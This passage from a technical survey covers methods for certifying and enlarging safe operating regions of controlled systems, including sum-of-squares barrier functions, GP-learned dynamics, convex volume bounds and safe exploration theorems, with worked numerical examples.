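The trace may still stop rising far from the best value. For example, suppose h and L are single numbers between 0 and 3, and the goal is to maximise h subject to (h − 1)(L − 1) ≥ 0.1. Starting from h = 0.5, the value of L that gives the most slack is 0. With L = 0, the largest permitted h is 0.9, and with h = 0.9, the only permitted L is 0. The search stops there even though h = 3 with L = 3 also satisfies the constraint, because reaching that solution requires changing both numbers at once.

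### The reported gain in volume

The clearest numerical result concerns a system with three states and no control:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₃², ẋ₂ = −x₂, ẋ₃ = −x₃.

With V = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the largest Lyapunov region is the ball V ≤ 8. The search returned

h = 7.9999 − 0.2850x₁² − 0.5652x₂² − 1.2828x₃² − 0.6685x₁x₂.

Wang and colleagues report that the volume grew by 297.4%. The determinant confirms this. The matrix of the quadratic part has the diagonal entries 0.2850, 0.5652 and 1.2828, and half of 0.6685 in the two places that couple x₁ and x₂. Its determinant is

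(0.2850 · 0.5652 − 0.33425²) · 1.2828 ≈ 0.0633.

The ball has determinant 1 and almost the same constant term, so the ratio of the volumes is 1/√0.0633, or about 3.974.

Most of the gain comes from one direction. The ball has radius 2.83, while the ellipsoid has half-axes of about 2.5, 3.2 and 11.3. V can rise only where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and this stops the ball from growing. The ellipsoid extends mainly in a direction where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

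A gain of 297.4% is little indication of how close the result is to the largest possible region. In this system, x₂ and x₃ decay exponentially whatever their starting values, so x₁ also tends to zero. Every trajectory therefore converges, and the true region is the whole space. The ellipsoid is finite because the search requires one particular V to decrease everywhere in it, and because h is quadratic.

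The same paper gives quadratic solutions for two systems with control, so their sizes can be computed the same way. The table also lists the trace of the coefficient matrix, including the constant term, for the first and last h.

| System | Starting size | Final size | Ratio | Starting trace | Final trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, no control | 94.8 | 376.7 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 5.87 |
| Two states, one input | 21.3 | 87.0 | 4.1 | 3.86 | 0.43 |
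| Three states, two inputs | 22.7 | 81.9 | 3.6 | −5.99 | 46.7 |

The regions grew by similar factors, but the traces did not change consistently with them. In the second system the trace ended lower than it started, although the algorithm is supposed to raise it. Wang and colleagues may have rescaled h before printing it. Multiplying h by a positive number changes the trace but not the region. In the first system, doubling the starting function would raise the trace from 5 to 10 without enlarging the region. The fixed multiplier L₁ limits such rescaling within one round, but L₁ can be smaller in the next round.

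The two controlled systems have no input limits. Wang and colleagues suggest restricting the coefficients of u(x) if the control becomes too large. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* includes input limits from the start. The method takes a small safe set and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it, then searches for a larger set and a new controller that steers the system from the larger set into the small one. The search again contains products of unknowns, needs a feasible starting point, and in general reaches only a local optimum.

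That method does not use the trace. In each round, it first maximises the level γ at which a function V still meets all the conditions, where γ is a threshold for V and not the constant in the barrier condition. It then looks for a new V that meets the conditions with some margin and whose region contains the old one, so states certified in earlier rounds stay certified. Using the trace can lose some certified states while gaining others, and the ellipsoid in the three-state example did lose part of the original ball.

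### The search on learned dynamics

All these searches need polynomial dynamics, which a GP usually does not provide. Huang and Han (2021), in *On Estimating the Probabilistic Region of Attraction for Partially Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, make the learned model polynomial. They replace the known non-polynomial terms with Chebyshev interpolants, which are polynomials that match a function at selected points. They then fit a GP with a polynomial mean to everything that remains, and run the alternating search on the result.

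The algorithm alternates between measuring and certifying. After each search, it finds the starting state in the current region whose predicted trajectory has the largest total uncertainty, and adds measurements along that trajectory to the data. The test systems have no control input, so an engineer would have to place the system at the chosen state by hand. In simulations with two and three states, ten rounds gave regions clearly larger than the initial Lyapunov regions. The certified regions changed from round to round but did not always grow.

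| System | Computing time, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 35.6 s | 168.3 s | 1,752.6 s |
| Three states | 406.4 s | 837.8 s | 1,329.4 s |

The guarantee is weaker than the reported probabilities suggest (95 to 97% for the two-state system). Huang and Han impose the barrier condition on the mean prediction without the penalty kσ. A GP interval only places the true dynamics near the mean, so if a region has no slack, a small error in the mean can be enough to break the certificate. Huang and Han also use the multiplier 2, which is too small for a whole region.

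Han and Huang (2022), in *Sum-of-Squares Program and Safe Learning On Maximizing the Region of Attraction*, add control inputs and a further loop that improves V. This loop addresses the limitation in the three-state example, where one fixed V kept the region small. On systems with two and three states, improving V gave visibly larger regions, but they report no volumes. They call the trace an approximation of the volume.

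The data for the two-state system came from a single 30-second simulated run starting at (−0.5, 0.2). The typical prediction error was 0.00009 on that run and 0.0003 on a second run starting at (−0.4, 0.4). Because the two runs started close together, the second tests the model only near the data used to fit it. No new measurements were taken after the search, so this experiment did not repeat the cycle.

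Han and Huang require the conditions to hold with the unknown term d included, but they do not specify how the solver covers every value of d in the GP interval. One way would be to bound σ from above by a polynomial and impose one condition for each combination of signs of the errors, which would require eight conditions for three uncertain components. Each condition is linear in h if the controller and multipliers are fixed.

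Both papers also rely on an error bound for Chebyshev interpolants that holds only for analytic functions (those that equal a power series around every point). The bound does not apply to their test systems, which contain the term √|eˣ cos x|, because this term has a sharp corner at x = π/2, inside the interval they use. The GP can learn the leftover error, but only where it has data.

### Linear systems

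For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu with a linear controller u = Kx, the search for the largest ellipsoid becomes convex after a change of unknowns. We can write the ellipsoid as xᵀW⁻¹x ≤ 1, where W is the inverse of the matrix M used earlier. Its volume is proportional to √det W, whose logarithm is concave in W, as a convex maximisation problem requires. In the first example of this section, averaging W instead of M gives a disc of area 6.68, larger than either ellipse.

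The ellipsoid is invariant if the matrix

(A + BK)W + W(A + BK)ᵀ

has no positive eigenvalue. This contains the product of the unknowns K and W, but the engineer can treat the whole product as a new unknown, Y = KW. The matrix becomes AW + WAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ, which is linear in W and Y. The limits on position and input are convex in these unknowns too, and K = YW⁻¹ recovers the controller afterwards.

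For the cart between two walls, the solution is the region

1.125x² + 0.570xv + 0.650v² ≤ 1,

with the controller u = −0.866x − 0.658v. Its area is 3.90, or 73% of the viability kernel, compared with 59% for the unit disc. The ellipse leans so that the cart moves more slowly when it is heading for the nearer wall. No other ellipse centred at the origin does better with a linear controller, and a solver can find this one without a good starting guess.

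A polytope, a region with flat sides, can follow the kernel more closely. The usual description fixes the directions of the sides and leaves their distances from the origin free. But the invariance condition applies at the corners, whose positions depend on these distances in a complicated way because moving a side can create or remove corners. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2026), in *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes*, avoid this problem by fixing in advance which sides meet at which corner. The corners are then linear functions of the distances, and the invariance condition for a linear system becomes convex.

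The volume can be maximised too, because its n-th root is concave within a configuration of n-dimensional polytopes, by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality. In three dimensions, a solver can therefore maximise the cube root. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) also describes convex problems for control invariant polytopes of maximal volume.

Houska and colleagues prove that, for any required accuracy, there is a single configuration whose polytopes approximate every bounded convex region that closely, so fixing the configuration need not rule out a close approximation to the best convex shape. Constructing it can take a lot of computation, particularly from three dimensions upwards, but an engineer needs to do it only once for each dimension and accuracy. The kernel of a linear system with convex limits is convex, so little is lost by considering only convex polytopes. A nonlinear system may have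 a kernel with dents or holes, which no convex polytope can match.

### A linear program that bounds the region from outside

There is also a convex formulation for nonlinear polynomial systems. Henrion and Korda introduced it for a related problem, reaching a target set, in *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems* (2012). Korda, Henrion and Jones adapted it to the viability kernel in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013).

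Korda and colleagues replace single trajectories with distributions. The initial distribution is like sand spread over the allowed set with a density of at most 1, where every grain moves according to the dynamics and must stay in the allowed set forever. An occupation measure records how much time the grains spend at each combination of state and control, with later times counting less. The equation linking this measure to the initial distribution is linear even when the dynamics are nonlinear, because the occupation measures of two piles of sand add when the piles are combined. Grains can stay in the allowed set only if they start in the kernel, so the largest possible amount of sand equals the kernel's volume, as Korda and colleagues prove. The volume of the largest safe region is therefore the value of a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

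Every linear program has a dual, a second program that bounds the first one from the other side. Here the dual looks for a function v such that

(∂v/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ βv(x)

at every allowed state and for every permitted control, with a constant β > 0. If v is negative at the start, it then falls at least exponentially whatever the controller does. But v is bounded on the allowed set, so the system must eventually leave. Every state with v < 0 is therefore irrecoverable, and the kernel lies inside the region where v ≥ 0.

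This condition is linear in v because it must hold for every control, whereas a barrier function needs only one control that works. Proving that the system must fail from certain states is therefore a convex problem, unlike proving that states are safe. Korda and colleagues accept the drawback that their regions contain the kernel but are generally not invariant. Such a region may include states from which the system is bound to fail, so a safety filter cannot use it as a certificate.

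The outer bound can still show how much a certified region leaves out. Take the system ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and allowed states |x| ≤ 2, and let β = 1. The function v = 1 − x² satisfies the dual condition, because the left-hand side is at most 2|x| − 2x², and v exceeds this by (1 − |x|)². Every state with |x| > 1 is therefore irrecoverable. The function v is also a control barrier function, since u = −x holds the state still whenever |x| ≤ 1. The outer and inner regions coincide, so no larger safe region exists.

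In practice, a solver restricts v to polynomials and uses sums of squares to enforce the inequalities. The computed bound on the volume approaches the true value from above as the degree rises. One example from Korda and colleagues is the cart with its speed also limited to 1. Its kernel then has area 11/3, about 92% of the allowed set, and they describe the approximation as fairly tight even at degree eight.

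Larger systems are harder because the number of unknowns in a polynomial of degree d grows like the d-th power of the number of states and inputs combined. For a double pendulum on a cart, with six states and two inputs, one solver took 110 seconds at degree four and another took 10 seconds. At degree six, the faster solver took 420 seconds and returned an inaccurate result.

### Convex programs for inner regions

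When the system has no control input u, the difficulty of choosing u does not arise, and the approach can certify regions from inside. *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2012) does this for regions of attraction. *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems* (Oustry, Tacchi and Henrion, 2019) does it for invariance over unlimited time. In terms of h, the second paper's program requires ḣ ≥ 0 at every allowed state and h ≤ 0 on the boundary of the allowed set, so a trajectory that starts with h > 0 can never reach that boundary.

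These conditions apply on a fixed set, so they are convex. As a convex substitute for the volume, the program also introduces a function w that is at least 0 and at least 1 − h everywhere, and minimises the integral of w over the allowed set. Since w is at least 1 wherever h ≤ 0, the integral is an upper bound on the volume left out of the region. The trace gives no such bound. Rescaling h also cannot produce a false improvement in the integral, as it can with the trace.

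Any solution that meets the conditions certifies a region, even if the solver stops before reaching the optimum. Oustry and colleagues prove that the certified region converges to the full invariant region as the degree rises, under two assumptions. Trajectories that leave must do so after a finite time on average, and trajectories must move strictly inwards wherever the region touches the boundary of the allowed set. The proof adds a slack variable to the program, which must be zero for the region to be invariant. In their experiment, the solver returned values of around 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for this variable, and forcing it to zero produced the same regions.

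That experiment used a two-state oscillator inside a disc. Polynomials of degree 12 and 14 gave good inner regions. At low degrees, the solver returned a polynomial so close to zero that rounding errors violated the constraints. At higher degrees, some coefficients reached 10⁵ or more, and the results again made little sense. Because the problem is convex, a good solution can be found in principle, but the solver works with limited precision.

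Engineers can use such a program on a controlled system if they choose the controller first. The resulting region is valid for that controller, but it may be much smaller than the region another controller could protect. Searching for the controller at the same time brings back the product of unknowns. In 2013, Korda and colleagues left inner regions for controlled systems to future research.

### Recent methods

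Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim for a valid region of useful size without solving the volume problem. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats discrete-time systems with bounded disturbances. Counterexample-guided methods propose a candidate h, look for a state where it fails, and use that state to correct the next candidate. The paper's stated goal is a robust invariant set that is "preferably sufficiently large", not the largest one.

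*BarrierBench* (2025) tests whether large language models can propose barrier certificates and matching controllers. For systems with control, its prompt includes the conditions for a valid certificate and a request for realistic control inputs, but no target for the size of the certified region. A model could meet these conditions with a region that covers little more than the given starting states.

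*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses neither the function h nor the optimisation. It divides the states into boxes and sorts these into those that form a certified invariant set, those outside the largest invariant set, and those it cannot yet classify. For the systems it covers, whose dynamics include a neural network, it reduces the search over infinitely many controls to a finite number of evaluations. The method produced certified regions in simulations of lane keeping and of navigation through a turbulent flow.

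The undecided boxes show where the certified region might still grow, which an alternating search or a trace cannot show. But the number of boxes, like the number of grid points, can grow exponentially with the number of states. The method also assumes so far that the dynamics are known exactly, and its developers list uncertain dynamics as future work. An engineer who is still learning the dynamics from data therefore cannot yet rely on it.

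## How far the region can grow and when it stops

The cycle of measuring and certifying cannot enlarge a region forever. When growth stops, the engineer needs to know whether the region already contains every safe state or whether it stopped growing for an avoidable reason. The answer depends on what counts as complete exploration.

The certified region cannot grow beyond the viability kernel. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) notes that the kernel contains every state that a CBF certifies. For the cart between two walls, the kernel has an area of 5.33. If the engineer fixes the shape of h, the limit is the largest valid region of that shape. With h = c − x² − v², for example, the cart's region can grow only to the unit disc, which has an area of 3.14, because a larger disc would extend past the walls. A machine that learns as it operates may face a tighter limit, which is the largest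 region it can reach from C₀ by safe steps. Each step certifies new states using only measurements from states the machine has already certified.

Completeness theorems cover only the region reachable by safe steps, because no safe algorithm can guarantee more. Suppose two machines behave identically throughout that region, but beyond it one is safe and the other is not. A safe algorithm collects the same data on both machines, so it must certify the same states on both. It therefore cannot certify a state that is unsafe on one machine, even if that state is safe on the other.

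### Growth by safe steps

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for Lyapunov regions. They fix a controller and a Lyapunov function V, and look for the largest sublevel set V ≤ c in which V decreases. As in the grid lemma, they require the margin V̇ < −Lτ at every grid point in the set, where τ is the grid spacing and L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇.

Their growth operator describes how far an algorithm could get if it knew V̇ to within an error ε at the states it has already certified. Start with a set S of grid points that pass the test, and find the largest sublevel set whose grid points all belong to S. Then add every grid point x for which some state x′ in that sublevel set satisfies

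V̇(x′) + ε + L‖x − x′‖ < −Lτ.

V̇ can rise by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x′ and x. If the sum is still below −Lτ, x passes even though the machine has never been there. (The paper prints V̇(x) in the first term, but the argument works only with the value at x′, which the paper's algorithm uses.) Repeating the step until it adds no more points gives the largest region that safe steps can reach.

A system with one state shows how this works. Let ẋ = −x + x³, which returns to 0 from every state with |x| < 1 and runs away from every state beyond that. With V = x², the rate is V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²), and L = 4 on the interval from −1 to 1. The operator can add a state only if

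2x²(1 − x²) > ε + 4τ.

The left-hand side is small near the rest point and near the edge of the true region, and peaks at 0.5 in between. Growth can therefore begin only if C₀ extends far enough, and it stops before the true edge.

| Grid spacing τ | Error ε | C₀ must reach | Growth ends near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
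| 0.125 | 0 | – | No growth |

With a spacing of 0.125 the region cannot grow at all, even if the engineer knows the dynamics perfectly.

The theorem replaces this perfect knowledge with GP intervals. At each state, the algorithm keeps only the values of V̇ that lie in every interval computed so far, so a state that passes once keeps passing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction. After a finite number of measurements, the certified region also contains everything the operator reaches with error ε, and nothing beyond what the operator reaches with no error.

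The proof counts grid points. If the region stops growing, repeated measurements eventually bring the uncertainty inside it below ε. Either the region then gains at least one grid point or exploration is complete. With N grid points in the final region, this can happen at most N + 1 times. The resulting bound is the smallest n for which

n/(βₙΓₙ) ≥ aM²(N + 1)/ε², with a = 8/ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).

Here M is the steepest slope of V, and βₙ and Γₙ come from the uniform GP bound. With M = 1, N = 1,000, σₙ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ measurements if Γₙ stays at 10. The theorem proves that exploration finishes, but the bound is too large to be a useful estimate of when.

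### What the theorem assumes

V must already decrease throughout C₀ for the true system, and it does not change as the algorithm learns. The true system must also have the same rest point as the model, so the unknown term must be zero there. A drone that is heavier than modelled violates this, because the modelled hover thrust does not balance its weight. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that without this assumption one could not prove convergence to the rest point, but could still show that the state stays bounded. Boundedness is closer to what a barrier certificate provides.

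The engineer also needs an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the unknown term. The proof uses B to set the width of the GP intervals and, partly, to calculate the Lipschitz constant L, which affects the margins for the gaps between grid points. If B is too low, the intervals may be too narrow and the margins too small.

Finally, the machine must be able to reach any state the algorithm selects. Staying safe on the way is easier, since any method that switches to the given controller at the boundary is sufficient. For machines that cannot reach every state, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest choosing only among states the machine can safely reach. The theorem doesn't cover this restricted choice, which may exclude measurements needed to enlarge the region.

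### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a simpler version of the algorithm that does not combine intervals from different rounds on the simulated inverted pendulum. Its motor was too weak to recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. C₀ contained leans of up to 5 degrees at up to 10 degrees per second.

The region computed from the engineer's linear model included unsafe states partly because the model's mass was too low. A torque that can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees would hold the lighter linear model at 43 degrees.

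The region learned from 100 measurements stayed inside the true one but was smaller than necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute this to the margin Lτ. They used a grid spacing of τ = 0.002 and expect a finer grid to enlarge the region.

The experiment is only weak evidence about completeness. The regions appear in a plot without their areas, so the share of the true region that the algorithm recovered is unknown. The experiment also used far fewer measurements than the theorem would require.

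### From a Lyapunov function to a barrier function

Much of the argument should carry over to a barrier function of fixed shape. Take h = c − V, where V is now any smooth function and the controller is still fixed. The barrier condition becomes

V̇(x) ≤ γ(c − V(x)).

Raising c enlarges the region and relaxes the condition at every state, so any state that already satisfies the condition still does. The algorithm can still use a Lipschitz constant to certify neighbouring states, and the system no longer needs a known rest point.

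But with a barrier function, growth can stop too early. A barrier function only has to stop the system from crossing the region's outer boundary, so V ≤ 1 and V ≤ 3 may both be valid while V ≤ 2 is not. An algorithm that has certified V ≤ 1 can jump to V ≤ 3 only if its measurements inside V ≤ 1 already give narrow enough intervals at V = 3. This problem does not arise with a Lyapunov function, because if V ≤ 2 fails as a Lyapunov region, every larger sublevel set fails too.

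In the quadrotor simulation, lowering μ also produced a sequence of regions, each containing the one before. But the braking the certificate required rose as 1/μ, so a state that passed with one value of μ could fail with the next, and each new value needed a complete check.

If the engineer redesigns h in every round, the counting proof no longer works. It relies on the region never losing a grid point, and a new h may exclude states that the old one certified. Because the search is non-convex, the final region would also depend on the solver and its starting point, even with perfect measurements.

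### A larger region may not contain the old one

Two ellipses for the cart show how a region can grow in area and still lose states. Suppose that the first certificate covers the unit disc, and that a later search returns the ellipse from the previous section,

1.125x² + 0.570xv + 0.650v² ≤ 1.

The area rises from 3.14 to 3.90, but the ellipse leaves out about 0.18 of the disc's area. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.5, for example, the disc's function is 0.11 and the ellipse's function is −0.11. From this state, the cart needs a distance of 0.125 to stop and has 0.2, so the state is recoverable. But if the cart is in this state when the program replaces the certificate, it will be outside the new certified region, and the new certificate cannot guarantee its safety.

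The engineer can avoid this by keeping the old certificate and using the union of the two regions. The old proof covered every d in the intervals used at the time, so later measurements cannot invalidate it if the true d was in those intervals. For the cart, the union has an area of about 4.07, or 76% of the viability kernel, compared with 73% for the ellipse alone.

*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a union of control invariant sets is also control invariant. From any state in the union, the controller can keep the system inside a region containing that state by following that region's certificate. The barrier function of the union is the pointwise maximum of the individual barrier functions.

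A filter run on its own keeps the system in the region it was built for. To use the whole union of regions, the system has to switch filters where regions overlap. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives sufficient conditions under which a controller that switches between filters keeps the system in the union.

Ong and colleagues instead build a single filter that changes the control continuously. It fully enforces the barrier condition for whichever function is largest and can relax the condition for the others. Where two functions tie for largest, one control has to satisfy both conditions. The separate certificates do not guarantee that such a control exists, so the engineer has to check. The cart's disc and ellipse pass this check. At the tie where the cart moves fastest towards the right-hand wall, an acceleration of −0.99 satisfies both conditions.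 In simulations of a spacecraft with weak actuators, combining several small regions gave a much larger operating region than a standard CBF did.

A union of certified regions also keeps any unsafe states that early certificates wrongly included, even after better certificates are added. The early certificates may be false if their intervals were too narrow, so an engineer who keeps them should test those intervals against later data and discard any certificate whose intervals fail.

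### Noise and shape

Sensor noise slows growth but need not stop it, because the GP averages repeated measurements. With σₙ = 0.1, about 400 measurements near one state reduce the half-width 2σ there to 0.01.

The controller has to withstand random disturbances that act on the machine itself, even after the engineer has learned everything else. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, the tolerance of the completeness theorem cannot fall below a limit proportional to the disturbance's size. For the cart, an unpredictable push of up to 0.19 keeps the certifiable area at 4.80 no matter how many measurements the engineer takes.

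A fixed shape for h, such as the cart's disc, limits how far the region can grow, and neither more data nor a finer grid can remove that limit. If the intervals are already narrow and the region has stopped growing, a different h is worth trying before another flight.

### Safe ways in and out

A learning machine may have to avoid a state that is itself safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study this problem in a world with finitely many states and known moves between them. The machine doesn't know which states are safe, but it can take noisy measurements of a safety value that varies smoothly from state to state.

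Turchetta and colleagues use a growth operator that adds a state only if it can be shown to be safe from existing knowledge, the machine can reach it in one move, and the machine has a safe route back. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm visits no unsafe state and, within a finite number of measurements, finds every state that this operator reaches with error ε.

The algorithm was tested in simulation on real terrain data from Mars, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover explored the plain around the crater and stayed out of it. With a version of the algorithm that didn't require a safe route back, the rover soon got stuck. With a version without the safety limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

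Returning to a known safe set is harder when the system moves continuously. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, assume known dynamics and an unknown constraint, such as where obstacles are. Their theorem guarantees that the system explores, up to a tolerance, every state from which it can safely return to a known safe set within a fixed time.

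The theorem does not apply to some machines. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere ahead. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to locate it, but cannot turn back once it is close. A safe algorithm must therefore stop well short of the obstacle and leave safe states unexplored. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually avoid this problem because they can manoeuvre in any direction near the boundary.

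*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* extends the approach to unknown dynamics, with a theorem about control policies instead of states. After finitely many rounds, the algorithm can certify every policy that is safe with some margin and reachable by gradual changes from its first safe policies. It does not discover safe policies that form a separate group, because reaching them would require trying policies that might be unsafe. The theorem also assumes that the machine can steer between any two states of its safe set under every dynamics model consistent with the data, which is a strong requirement when the model is still poor.

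### Choosing where to measure

The quadrotor algorithm's rule of measuring at the most uncertain state can waste flights on states where the uncertainty does not limit the region.

Turchetta and colleagues call a certified state an expander if the most favourable plausible measurement there would enlarge the region by certifying at least one new state. Their algorithm measures at the most uncertain expander. On the Mars terrain, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Choosing the most uncertain safe state, whether or not it was an expander, covered only a small part of that area in the same number of iterations.

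Prajapat and colleagues prove that measuring at the boundary is enough for complete exploration, so the machine can skip measuring much of the interior. It also doesn't have to find the most uncertain state, since any state whose interval is at least as wide as the tolerance will do. Their bound on the number of measurements uses a newer GP bound and does not depend on a grid. With the same illustrative numbers as before, it gives about 11,000 measurements instead of 2.5 × 10¹⁴. The two bounds apply to different problems, but some machines could collect 11,000 measurements.

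In simulations by Prajapat and colleagues, a wheeled robot explored ten random environments four times each and stayed safe in all 40 runs of each version of the algorithm. The versions that chose a new target after every measurement finished sooner than the version that first returned to the safe set. However, the explored area is plotted as a share of the largest area explored, so 100% does not confirm that the robot found everything.

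Both studies used narrower intervals in their experiments than their theorems require. The Mars test used a multiplier of √2 (84% confidence at a single state), and the robot tests used √3 (92%). The robot's environments were also drawn at random from a GP, which favours a method based on GPs.

### Safe learning without a completeness theorem

Brogat-Motte and colleagues study systems with random disturbances, where each trial tests one control policy and should end in a region from which the system can start again. They prove that the tested policies meet the required safety level, that their algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds, and that its predictions are accurate for the policies it has certified. They give no guarantee about the size of the certified set, which they leave to future work, and they note that exploration may stop before it covers all the safe policies connected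 to the starting one.

Their definition of safety is also weaker than forward invariance. It limits the probability of being outside the allowed set at each moment, not the probability of ever leaving. For example, if every trajectory spends a tenth of its time outside, at random moments, the probability of being outside is 10% at each moment, even though every trajectory leaves.

In a simulation by Brogat-Motte and colleagues, a strict limit on failures restricted learning. After 1,000 rounds with a permitted failure probability of 10%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 over 1,000 test policies. Predicting zero for policies that are safe 84% of the time would give about the same error. With no limit, the error fell to 0.0023. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of the policy space the algorithm had covered.

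Tonini and colleagues prove that the system stays in a certified region with high probability, but not that the region reaches any particular size. They state the theorem for the set of all states that pass the test, but their proof shows that the system stays in a sublevel set of V, so it requires every state in that sublevel set to pass. They measured the region's growth on the two-state system described earlier.

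| Round | Size of the certified set | Test points inside the 95% intervals | Average σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,993 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 2 | 3,867 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 3 | 3,900 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 4 | 4,958 | 100% | 0.117 |
| 7 | 5,095 | 100% | 0.084 |
| 11 | 5,217 | 100% | 0.052 |
| 12 | 5,098 | 100% | 0.052 |

The set grew by 27.7% overall, but it shrank in four of the eleven steps between rounds. Nearly all the growth came in round 4, when the model improved sharply. From then on, the average uncertainty σ fell by more than half while the set grew by less than 3%, so something other than uncertainty, such as the input limits or the fixed quadratic V, was probably limiting its growth.

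Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The levels stayed in this range over five rounds and about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety layer, one level fell to 44.8% while the controller was aiming for 45.2%, so the test was not very demanding. They say that the certified region expanded as data came in, but they give no final size for the tanks. The 27.7% figure is for the two-state system.

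If the quadrotor algorithm's stopping rule had been applied to the two-state system, the search would have ended after round 2. The set at that point was smaller than the first one, and the largest gain came two rounds later.

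## Where the first safe region comes from

Every safety argument for an expanding region is a proof by induction. It shows that if region Cₙ is valid, then Cₙ₊₁ is valid too, but it also needs a valid first region, C₀. The engineer has to certify C₀ before the machine has collected any data of its own.

The bound on the unknown term d therefore has to come from prior knowledge, which may be wrong. Suppose the engineer assumes that the push on the cart is at most 0.75, but the true push is a constant 0.9 towards the right-hand wall. From about 18% of C₀, the cart then hits the wall even under full braking. For example, the certificate allows a speed of 0.71 in the middle of the track. At that speed the cart needs a distance of 2.5 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of 0.55.

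The cart could detect a constant push while standing still, and the engineer could withdraw the certificate in time. But if the push is strong only near the wall, the cart may not detect it until it can no longer stop. Later regions can be wrong for the same reason, because the assumptions behind C₀ also set the width of the GP's intervals wherever there are no data.

Sometimes the engineer knows too little at first to start the system safely anywhere. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2020) study this problem for discrete-time linear systems in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories*. The engineer specifies the set of dynamics that could be true, and may start the system only where all of them keep it in the allowed set. Their algorithm either recovers the true dynamics from one-step trajectories or proves that safe learning is impossible.

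Suppose a system's next state is x⁺ = ax, where a is unknown and the allowed states are |x| ≤ 1. If a is known to lie between −2 and 2, starting at 0.5 is safe for one step, and measuring the next state without noise reveals a. If a could be any number, the only safe start is 0, but the next state is then always 0, so measuring it reveals nothing about a. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) also treats the stricter requirement that the state stay in the allowed set forever. If a could be 2, even a start at 0.001 is unsafe in this sense, because the state could double at every step until it leaves the set.

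### Local models, trusted controllers and past records

Near a rest point, an engineer can approximate the dynamics with a linear model and add a margin for the terms it omits. This assumes the margin is large enough, which the engineer cannot verify from the linear model alone. For example, the earlier system ẋ = −x + x³ has the linear model ẋ = −x. Using only that model, an engineer would certify any interval around 0, but the true system diverges when |x| > 1. A margin of 0.5|x| covers the omitted x³ term only up to |x| of about 0.71.

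*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* explicitly assumes a known safe starting set. It suggests drawing several models that fit the available knowledge and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them near the rest point. This method assumes the models are representative of the true system.

A second source is a trusted controller. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), a safety controller overrides the learned one near the boundary of the initial safe set. CRABS, Luo and Ma's learning algorithm, also starts from a safe policy. Such a controller may be trusted because of a model and a disturbance bound, which could be wrong, or because it has worked before, under conditions that could change. The first safe region often depends on human judgement too. According to *On the Equilibrium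 between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), most safety filters rely on constraints that people designed.

Records of safe operation show only that the machine has been safe so far, although they seem to need fewer assumptions. For example, a cart that leaves the left-hand wall at a speed of 2.1 and brakes fully breaks no rule for 1.46 time units, even though no control could have kept it from eventually breaking one.

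Records may also contain little information about emergency controls. Suppose the cart accelerates at θu, where θ is the unknown strength of its motor and brakes, and each measured acceleration has an error of 0.1. A measurement under full braking (u = −1) gives θ to within about 0.1, while one under gentle braking (u = −0.05) gives it only to within about 2. The engineer needs 400 measurements under gentle braking to estimate θ as precisely as one under full braking.

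### When no control satisfies the condition

The robust barrier condition used so far has the same uncertainty penalty for every control. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, instead learn f(x) + g(x)u as a whole, so the penalty depends on u. Their condition is

(∂h/∂x)m(x, u) − L_hβ√(σ₁²(x, u) + … + σₙ²(x, u)) ≥ −α(h(x)).

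Here m(x, u) is the GP's prediction of ẋ, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its i-th component, and L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. The multiplier is

β = B + σₙₒᵢₛₑ√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(n/δ))),

where n is the number of state variables, σₙₒᵢₛₑ is the noise level, Γ is the information gain, and B now bounds the RKHS norm itself. The bound holds for all states and controls at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

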